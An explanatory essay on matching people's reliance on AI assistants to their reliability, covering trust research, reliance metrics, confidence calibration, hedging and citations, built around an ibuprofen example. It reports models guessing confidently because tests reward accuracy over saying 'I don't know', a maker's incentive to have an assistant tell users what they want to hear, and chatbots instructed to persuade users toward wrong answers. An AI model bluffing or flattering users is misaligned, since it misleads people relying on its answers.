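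Lange thinks few current AI systems are reliable enough, and open enough to checking, to earn default deference. Narrow medical-imaging systems can come close after rigorous clinical validation. A general assistant covers far more subjects, so a user often won't know whether it has earned deference on the subject in question. Refusing to follow it in every such case would cause a lot of under-reliance. It makes more sense to accept an unverified answer about a film's plot and to check one about kidneys.

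### Judging a machine as novices judge experts

Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, their interests, and their track records. All five need some adjustment when the expert is a machine.

Novices can't assess most of an expert's technical arguments, but they can watch a debate and see who has an answer to the other's points. Goldman regards quick and smooth replies as a weak sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness can also produce them. Such replies are no sign of expertise in an AI assistant, since it replies just as smoothly when it is wrong. A user can still check the parts of a medical argument that require no training, such as whether the leaflet for their tablets really mentions ibuprofen.

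Agreement between sources is still useful if they are partly independent. A pharmacist, who can draw on training and experience with patients, gives a better second opinion than another AI assistant.

Credentials transfer less well to AI. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement by other experts, who certify that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. Passing a medical exam shows that a model can answer exam questions, but a doctor's qualification normally also reflects supervised work with patients. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is an independent test of the version the user has, on the kind of question they are asking.

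Interests still matter, though mainly those of the company that makes the assistant. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An assistant earns no fee, but its maker might profit from advertising painkillers or from having the assistant tell people what they want to hear. The pages that an assistant draws on can have sponsors too.

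Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices who don't know the right answers can still use track records when those answers become obvious later. Only an expert can predict that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in the street that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked.

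This kind of evidence can be better for machines than for people, because a laboratory can put 10,000 questions with known answers to a model but not to a pharmacist. One user's experience is much less informative. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly, so a perfect run of 20 does not show that an assistant is much more accurate than 90%. The run is also weak evidence of how well the assistant answers questions about drug interactions if most of the questions were about recipes, or if the maker has since replaced the model.

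### The painkiller question, step by step

Someone who wants to know whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets could proceed as follows:

1. Before asking, decide what you think and why. An opinion that you form after reading the answer is no longer independent of it.
2. Tell the assistant the names of all your tablets and any kidney problems, then ask whether they change the advice. If you don't know the names, find the packets first.
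3. Compare the answer with a source that does not depend on the assistant, such as the leaflet or a pharmacist. If they disagree, don't act on the assistant's answer.
4. Consider what would happen if the answer were wrong. The worse the result, the more confident you need to be.

The last step can make your own opinion decisive. If wrongly taking ibuprofen would do ten times as much harm as wrongly going without it, taking it makes sense only if the chance that it is safe is above 10/11, or about 91%. With the illustrative figures used earlier, that chance is 90% after an assistant's reassurance, which is just too low. If you had independently thought that ibuprofen was safe, the chance would be 95%, which is high enough. If you had thought it was unsafe, the chance would be 79%, which is too low even though the assistant would still be more likely to be right than you.

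The person with the bad back doesn't need to calculate anything, because the assistant lacked information that they had, and they had no evidence that anyone had tested the assistant on drug combinations. They should not take the ibuprofen until they have told a doctor or pharmacist what else they take.

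## Measuring whether reliance matches reliability

The company that runs an AI assistant needs to know whether, across thousands of users, people follow too many wrong answers or ignore too many right ones. Engineers faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes failures of both kinds. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

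Lee and See wanted designers to aim for appropriate reliance rather than trust. They noted that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Trust can be too high or too low overall, and it can also be too coarse to reflect differences in reliability. Someone might trust an assistant that is right 95% of the time barely more than one that is right 60% of the time, or trust the same assistant equally on film plots and drug combinations.

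### What trust questionnaires miss

Asking people how much they trust an assistant is easy, but their answers predict their behaviour poorly. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people judge whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Afterwards the participants filled in a trust questionnaire. Their trust scores had a correlation of 0.25 with how often they agreed with the AI, so trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement.

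Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a stronger correlation of 0.425 among 208 people who used an AI to check factual claims. But they report negative correlations within each of their three experimental groups. The groups had similar levels of trust and reliance, so the overall and within-group correlations are hard to reconcile, and one set may be a mistake. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust and found that only trust in the AI's competence weakly predicted reliance, while the other kinds did not predict it.

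People have reasons to rely on a system they distrust. A student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much as those who knew more.

Trust and reliance also don't always change together. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, researchers made a system more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. People's use of its advice changed accordingly, but their trust ratings didn't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found something like the reverse. Some participants had four conversations with a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer, and they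 learned the right answer after each one. They later rated it as often wrong, at 5.6 on a 7-point scale. Yet 61% adopted its answer in the fifth conversation. Because participants had felt unsure about that question, the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Even if trust predicted reliance perfectly, a trust score could not show whether the answers people followed were right. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use AI, makes this point and recommends keeping trust and reliance separate. Once researchers have measured people's behaviour, a short trust questionnaire can still help explain it.

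### What to record

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty of them used a two-step procedure, in which participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Each question with two possible answers normally ends in one of these ways:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
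|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gave in to bad advice |
| Right | Right | Right | They agreed and were right |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | They agreed and were wrong |

Older measures count the last row as over-reliance, because the person ended up with the AI's wrong answer. Newer ones leave it out, because the person had already made the same mistake alone. They use only the four rows in which the person and the AI disagreed:

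right advice followed = took good advice ÷ (took good advice + rejected good advice)

wrong advice followed = gave in to bad advice ÷ (gave in to bad advice + resisted bad advice)

Two other common measures ignore whether the advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *agreement fraction* as how often people's decisions match the AI's advice, and the *switch fraction* as how often they adopt it after first disagreeing. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants agreed with the AI 73% of the time, but those who first disagreed switched only 35% of the time. Much of the agreement came from people who already held the same view. Unless participants answer before seeing the advice, researchers can't tell these people from those who deferred.

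### A thousand questions

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 850 right. Working alone, its users would get 60% of those 850 questions right and 60% of the other 150. When they disagree with the assistant, they follow its advice 95% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. When they agree, they keep their answer.

On the 850 questions the assistant answers correctly, users start with 510 right answers and 340 wrong ones, 323 of which they correct with its help. On the 150 it answers incorrectly, they start with 90 right answers and keep only 18. They end up with 510 + 323 + 18 = 851 correct answers, well above the 600 they would get alone but only one more than they would get by copying every answer.

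Suppose the company adds a safeguard. If the safeguard halves the rate at which users follow wrong advice and changes nothing else, users get 887 right. But if it is a blanket warning that also makes them follow less of the right advice, they get 836 right, which is fewer than with no warning.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95% | 80% | 851 |
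| Safeguard that affects only wrong advice | 95% | 40% | 887 |
| Blanket warning | 80% | 40% | 836 |
| Perfect judgement | 100% | 0% | 940 |

The blanket warning fails because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones. Each percentage-point drop in how often people follow right advice loses 3.4 correct answers, while the same drop for wrong advice gains only 0.9. To break even, a safeguard therefore has to reduce how often people follow wrong advice by almost four points for every point it reduces how often they follow right advice. If the assistant got 950 questions right, the figure would be nearly thirteen. Warnings that only make people doubtful therefore do more damage as assistants improve, so a safeguard needs to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

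A popular summary score can improve even when users get fewer answers right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) calculates this score by dividing the rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. In the example, the blanket warning leads users to get fewer answers right, yet it raises the ratio from about 1.2 to 2 and widens the gap between the two rates from 15 points to 40. Anyone choosing between safeguards should therefore work out how many correct answers each would produce at the assistant's real accuracy.

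They should also consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that on the 150 questions the assistant calls a dangerous painkiller safe, and a mistake there does ten times as much harm as a mistake on the other 850. Without a warning, users make 17 mistakes on the 850 questions and 132 on the 150, for a total harm of 17 + 1,320 = 1,337. With the blanket warning, they make 68 and 96, for a total of 68 + 960 = 1,028. The blanket warning would then be worth having even though it reduces accuracy, but the safeguard that affects only wrong advice would still be better, with a total of 17 + 960 = 977.

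### Whether a person with AI does better than either alone

In the example, users with the assistant barely beat the assistant alone, but in most experiments that make this comparison, they do worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results, mostly from AI systems older than today's assistants. People with AI did better than people alone but worse, on average, than the better of people alone and AI alone.

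*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. The overall pattern is more believable because it agrees with the earlier work, which used almost entirely different studies.

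The result of combining a human with an AI depends heavily on which is better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when the human was the stronger partner and lost 0.54 when the AI was. The example of the 1,000 questions suggests why. If the assistant got 950 right and users followed its advice at the same rates as before, they would reject 19 right answers and only 6 wrong ones. They would end up with 937 right, 13 fewer than if they had copied every answer.

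In one exception, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than GPT-4o alone. Working with the model improved their answers even on questions it could not solve, presumably because it helped them think rather than giving them the answer. People would probably add less to a stronger model on the same questions.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the usual experiments understate how well people can work with AI. They re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, people and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. With both explanations and feedback,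 they scored 0.30 above. That second estimate rests on only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

Even if a medical assistant does better than patients in tests, a patient shouldn't simply obey it. In a quiz, the person and the AI usually see the same information, but the person with the bad back knew which tablets they took and the assistant didn't. *AutoAnalysis* found better joint results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is only a correlation.

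### Choosing a test

A realistic test of an accurate assistant needs many questions. Estimating a rate of about 80% for wrong advice to within five points takes roughly 250 cases in which the person was right at first and the assistant was wrong. If people alone are right 60% of the time, collecting them takes about 830 questions when the assistant is wrong half the time, but about 8,300 when it is wrong 5% of the time. Even more are needed if the same people answer repeatedly, because their answers tend to be alike.

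Many researchers therefore make the AI wrong more often. Warren and colleagues made half the advice wrong. Spillner and colleagues simulated an AI that was right 73% of the time, because simple real models scored above 95% on the task while people managed about 70%. Seven of the papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed also used simulated systems. This saves money, but invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and people may check more when they keep seeing errors. A company could use a test with many errors to compare designs cheaply, then run a larger test of the best design at the assistant's real error rate. Both tests should use mistakes the assistant has actually made.

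The choice of participants also matters. Twenty of the 22 papers used novices, and in *AutoAnalysis* people recruited through online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants. Tests of an assistant for pharmacists should involve pharmacists, and tests of a public assistant that answers questions about painkillers should include people who take blood-pressure tablets, since a wrong answer could harm them most.

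Most experiments also measure only first impressions. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study lasted one session, with about 30 questions and no feedback. Longer use can change the result in either direction, depending on what people learn from it. In a later experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned the right answers were persuaded 67% of the time by a chatbot that had always been right, and 21% of the time by one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the accurate chatbot and 48% for the inaccurate one, so people gained nothing from the chatbot's track record. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to be persuasive, which makes this a harsher test than ordinary use. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human AI interactions*, a doctoral dissertation, found that people grew more tolerant of an AI's errors as they became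 familiar with it, sometimes inappropriately. A company should therefore repeat its test on people who have used the assistant for several weeks.

The test itself can also change how people behave. One experiment found that asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but in a later experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who answered first followed more wrong advice than people who saw the AI's answer straight away. Filling in a trust questionnaire may also affect behaviour, which Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) set out to test, so it is safer to leave the questionnaire until the end.

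To check whether giving a first answer changes how people use an assistant's advice, a company can randomly assign them to three groups. One group answers without the assistant, another sees its answers immediately, as in ordinary use, and the third gives a first answer before seeing the advice. If the last two groups give similar final answers, the two-step procedure probably hasn't distorted much. The group without the assistant also shows how often people would make the assistant's mistakes on their own, which matters when the wrong answer is tempting, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

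### Signs that the measurement has failed

People can like a new feature more but catch no more mistakes. Warren and colleagues gave some participants a written explanation of the AI's verdict and gave others only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Participants rated the explanation as more helpful, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for the percentage. But those with the explanation followed 76% of the right verdicts and 39% of the wrong ones, compared with 73% and 36% in the other group, which was not a reliable difference in reliance. A company that collected only the ratings would have judged the explanation a success.

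Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had used an AI system for reviewing research papers for about 15 minutes. Participants rated its usability at 3.8 out of 5, and 35% reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The system required users to approve its work at several points, but the survey recorded only opinions, so it can't show whether people who approved a summary would have noticed a false statement in it. To find out, the researchers could have put known errors into some summaries and counted how many people corrected them, and how many "corrected" sentences that were already right.

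A rise in overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. When the assistant in the example improves from 850 right answers to 950, its users improve from 851 to 937. That gain comes entirely from the better model, because users still give in to 80% of the wrong advice they could have resisted. A company that reports only how much its product helps people can also hide that those people would do better by copying the product's answers. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis*, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone.

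## Showing how sure the system is

If an assistant marked its doubtful answers, users could check those and accept the rest. A developer building this signal first has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and then show that estimate in a way people understand and act on.

### What makes a confidence estimate good

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. To test this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group with the share that turned out right. Here are invented results for 100 answers about medicines:

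| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of answers:

(20 × 5 + 30 × 10 + 50 × 15) ÷ 100 = 11.5 points

The figure ignores direction, so it would be the same for an assistant that was too modest. This one is overconfident in every group.

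A low calibration error doesn't make an estimate useful. The assistant got 72 answers right, so if it had put "72% confident" on all 100, its error would have been zero, but nobody could have used the number to decide which answers to check. Researchers also measure *discrimination*, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They usually use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the table it is about 0.62, if ties count as half.

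The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used it to compare 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a random but calibrated baseline. Two models beat the human tester, which is encouraging, though one person is a weak basis for comparison. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better.

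None of these scores measures how many falsehoods reach the user. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it gives every answer 0% confidence. To be useful, the confidence has to change what the assistant or the user does.

### Three ways to estimate confidence

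The most direct method uses the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested it on two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. For each multiple-choice question, they took the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the highest as the model's confidence. The models were overconfident, but their confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.75.

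This works less well for ordinary prose. "A short course is usually safe" and "most people can take it for a few days" mean much the same, but the model divides its probability between them and many other phrasings. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem for trivia questions by giving a small version of GPT-4o its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and reading the probability of "true". That probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.78. Post-training can also distort the probabilities. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that fine-tuning often sharpens them, making the model look more certain, and that training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct.

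A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is only more generated text, from a model that has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. That is a fair warning about untrained models but too strong as a general claim, since two of the models in *ConfidenceBench* did better than a person. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), asking can work better than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. The paper also reports systematic overconfidence, large effects from how the question is worded, and no method of asking that is always best.

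Developers can train a model to do this better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, explain that rewarding a model only for right answers can damage its calibration, because a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. They added a Brier score to the reward, and both accuracy and calibration improved. The Brier score works as an incentive because honesty minimises it. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, its expected penalty is:

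*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*²

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating or by being falsely modest.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, it tends to make up something different each time, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

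Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on four leading models in February 2026, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood, and otherwise the system declined to answer. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the scores they published:

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
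|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it required running the model three times instead of once. It misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception about ibuprofen will probably repeat it however often someone asks.

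All three methods also estimate only whether an answer suits the question as typed, and this weakness matters more for the person with the bad back. "A few days of ibuprofen is fine for most people" may deserve 95% confidence as a general statement, and the model may repeat it ten times out of ten, but neither fact shows whether ibuprofen is safe to take with this person's tablets.

### Why models guess, and what would discourage it

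The consistency check cut errors heavily, but it also lowered the share of right answers for every model. A developer whose product is ranked by accuracy therefore has a reason to leave it out. Kalai and colleagues described this reward for guessing in 2025. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but under its marking guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

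Accuracy scores don't show how often a model gives wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that, on the same factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its GPT-5-mini got 16.0%, so o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong because it answered nearly everything, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest.

Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

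*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, but one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 and should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9.

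Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty, so that a model can adapt to it as a student would. When instructed to guess freely, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2%. Its earlier score had been lower because of caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

The four models in the 2026 test abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that developers can't assume a model will follow an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure".

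Users of a real product don't state a penalty with their question, so the company has to choose the threshold. It could base the threshold on the harm a mistake would do. If wrongly taking ibuprofen is ten times as bad as wrongly going without it, the penalty is 10 points, which gives the same 91% threshold as for the person deciding whether to take it. Kalai and colleagues think that matching penalties to real harms is impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the user and the situation. It is much easier for a company that makes an assistant for a single setting, such as a pharmacy.

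A model that abstains from a full answer can also still say something useful. In their account, the aim is to give the most useful response in which the model is at least *t* confident. A model that doesn't know the exact date of someone's birthday might still be sure enough to say "sometime in autumn". An assistant that can't safely approve ibuprofen could still say with confidence that some blood-pressure tablets make it dangerous.

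### What people believe the system knows

Even a good confidence estimate doesn't help users who never see it. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question with the model's answer and its usual explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence contained information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

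A second set of experiments varied the wording and length of the explanations. They began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and ranged from a single sentence of about nine words to a paragraph of around a hundred. People's confidence followed the wording, as it should, but it also rose with length, even though longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If anything, people did slightly worse with the long explanations, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.57 for the single sentences. A developer who adds three paragraphs of background to a doubtful answer may therefore make people believe it more.

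Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. There, people's confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing ratings, but it suggests that a few words at the start of an answer can convey much of the information in the model's probabilities if they match its confidence.

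However, it did not help people choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants could use only their own knowledge and the model's response. Most knew little about the subjects, so when they could see that an answer was doubtful, they had no better one to replace it with.

### Words, percentages, marks and refusals

The wording that introduces an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These rates are all multiples of 4%, so each probably rests on a small number of judgements. Still, the 28-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" should worry developers who don't control which of these phrases a model uses.

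Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested such phrases on medical questions. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no questions that few could answer unaided. Everyone could search the web. One group worked without AI, while the others saw answers from a fictional search assistant that was wrong half the time. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

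People who saw no hedges got 63.9% of the questions right, and people who saw first-person hedges got 72.8%. The gain came from questions the assistant got wrong, where people's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 47.8%. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. But people without any AI, nearly all of whom had searched the web, did at least as well as those who saw first-person hedges, getting 74.2% right.

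The hedges helped even though Kim and colleagues had placed them at random, so that a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on answers without a hedge as on those with one, so the hedges seem to have made them warier of the assistant in general. They also searched the web for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of the others. These searches may explain why the hedges improved people's final answers here but not in the work of Steyvers and colleagues, since doubt is more useful to someone who can look elsewhere.

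Random hedges would help less if the assistant were more accurate. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by about 8 points when the assistant was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when it was right. At those rates, random hedging would do more harm than good once the assistant was right more than about 70% of the time. These differences are rough, but they support the same conclusion as the earlier thousand-question example of a blanket warning, which is that a good assistant has to hedge mainly on its wrong answers.

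Users can interpret the same confidence percentage differently, even though percentages look more exact than words. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but the interviewees disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

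The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence. Others had only source icons, and some had neither. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

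The signals made very little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. People trusted percentages least and plain labels most, but that gap was also small and disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Each participant saw a single screenshot about someone else's problem, and the experiment measured opinions rather than reliance. A person who sees the signal change from one answer to the next might learn to use it. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that showing "30%" under a dangerous dose would alarm people.

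Developers can also colour the doubtful parts of an answer, but studies of this approach have had mixed results. Colouring could pick out one shaky statement among nine solid ones, and one of Warren's interviewees suggested it unprompted. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them spot its errors, perhaps because they took the unmarked words as approved. Marking the relations between pieces of information led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. A single signal for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Warren and colleagues cite one earlier study in which highlighting made answers easier to check, and another in which it reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more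 correct answers.

Coloured marks also can't show an omission, such as the missing question about the tablets, because they only apply to text that is in the answer.

Refusal is the only one of these signals that a user can't overlook. It makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and people tend to ignore warnings. Many people may ignore them, as suggested by the participants who nearly stopped saying "I don't know" once they had an AI answer. But refusal also removes right answers. In the consistency check, Grok 4 lost 13 right answers in every 100 questions to avoid 32 wrong ones. That is worth it for the dose of a heart drug, but most people would rather have a guess for film trivia.

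### Whether showing doubt backfires

Many people suspect that an assistant that hedges everything will teach them to ignore its hedges, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right. If it hedges all 100, a hedged answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, which the user would have assumed anyway. If it hedges 3 of the 5 wrong answers and 10 of the 95 right ones, a hedged answer has a 23% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 2%, which makes the hedges useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate, as one would expect if the hedges were unrelated to mistakes.

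Even in the good version, 10 of the 13 hedged answers are right, so someone who checks them will usually find nothing wrong and may stop checking. Giving the reason for the doubt would help, because people would not have to guess it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people thought the assistant hedged because it couldn't find a good answer. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, and people who think that have little reason to check.

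Companies may also worry that expressing doubt will drive users away, and some evidence supports this. First-person hedges lowered people's intention to use the assistant from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, and one participant complained that the assistant was too "non-committal" to trust. Impersonal hedges didn't lower intention to use, but they did less to prevent mistakes. The fictional assistant hedged half its answers, far more than a good one would need to, so the drop would probably be smaller in practice.

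Overconfidence can also lose users' trust, but mainly when they find out that an answer was wrong. One of Warren's interviewees said he would be "very mad" at a confident wrong answer and would probably stop using AI. In the experiment, when people learned whether the answers were right, trust fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, though it may have started higher. Outside experiments, people often never learn that a medical answer was wrong. A company that looks only at how many users return next week could therefore find that confident answers bring more of them back. This seems to me the most serious objection, and better wording won't remove it. Tests that penalise errors would at least let a careful company show buyers what its caution achieves.

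A confident answer can still be wrong. In the table of 100 medicine answers, 10 of the 28 mistakes were made at 95% confidence, more than in either of the other groups. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant would be wrong once in every 20 answers at that level. If people take high confidence to mean they don't need to check, a confidence display could make those mistakes harder to catch. When a mistake could put someone in hospital, the assistant should suggest checking the answer even if its confidence is high.

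### Two wordings of the painkiller answer

An assistant could add doubt to its answer about ibuprofen like this:

> I'm not completely sure, but a few days of ibuprofen at the ordinary dose should be fine for most people whose blood pressure is under control. Please consult a doctor if you have concerns.

The first-person hedge would probably make some readers more careful. But they can't tell whether the assistant is unsure about the dose, the research or their own case, and the last sentence could follow almost any medical answer. Someone who takes ramipril and a diuretic learns no more from it than someone on a safer tablet.

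A better version puts the doubt where it belongs:

> I can't tell whether ibuprofen is safe for you until I know which blood-pressure tablets you take. Taken with some combinations, such as ramipril and a diuretic, it can damage your kidneys within days. Could you tell me the names on the packets, or ask a pharmacist, before you take any?

This answer is about as short, so it doesn't gain credibility from length. It states the general danger without hedging because the evidence for it is good, and it leaves open only the question it can't answer. The person with the bad back learns that the missing fact is on a packet in the bathroom cabinet, and that they should read it before taking the first tablet.

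## Giving citations that support the claims

The improved painkiller answer warned of kidney damage, and anyone who wants to check that warning needs a page that confirms it. AI assistants usually provide working links, but the linked pages often don't support the claims. Most readers never find out because they rarely open the links.

### How a citation gets attached

Many assistants cite while they write. The software labels each page it has retrieved, the model writes a page's label after a sentence, and the software turns the label into a link. Other systems write the answer first, then look for pages that match each sentence. Because the answer is already written, this search may turn up pages that agree with a mistake in it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of the two methods, which found a trade-off between how many claims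 get a citation and how many of the citations are correct.

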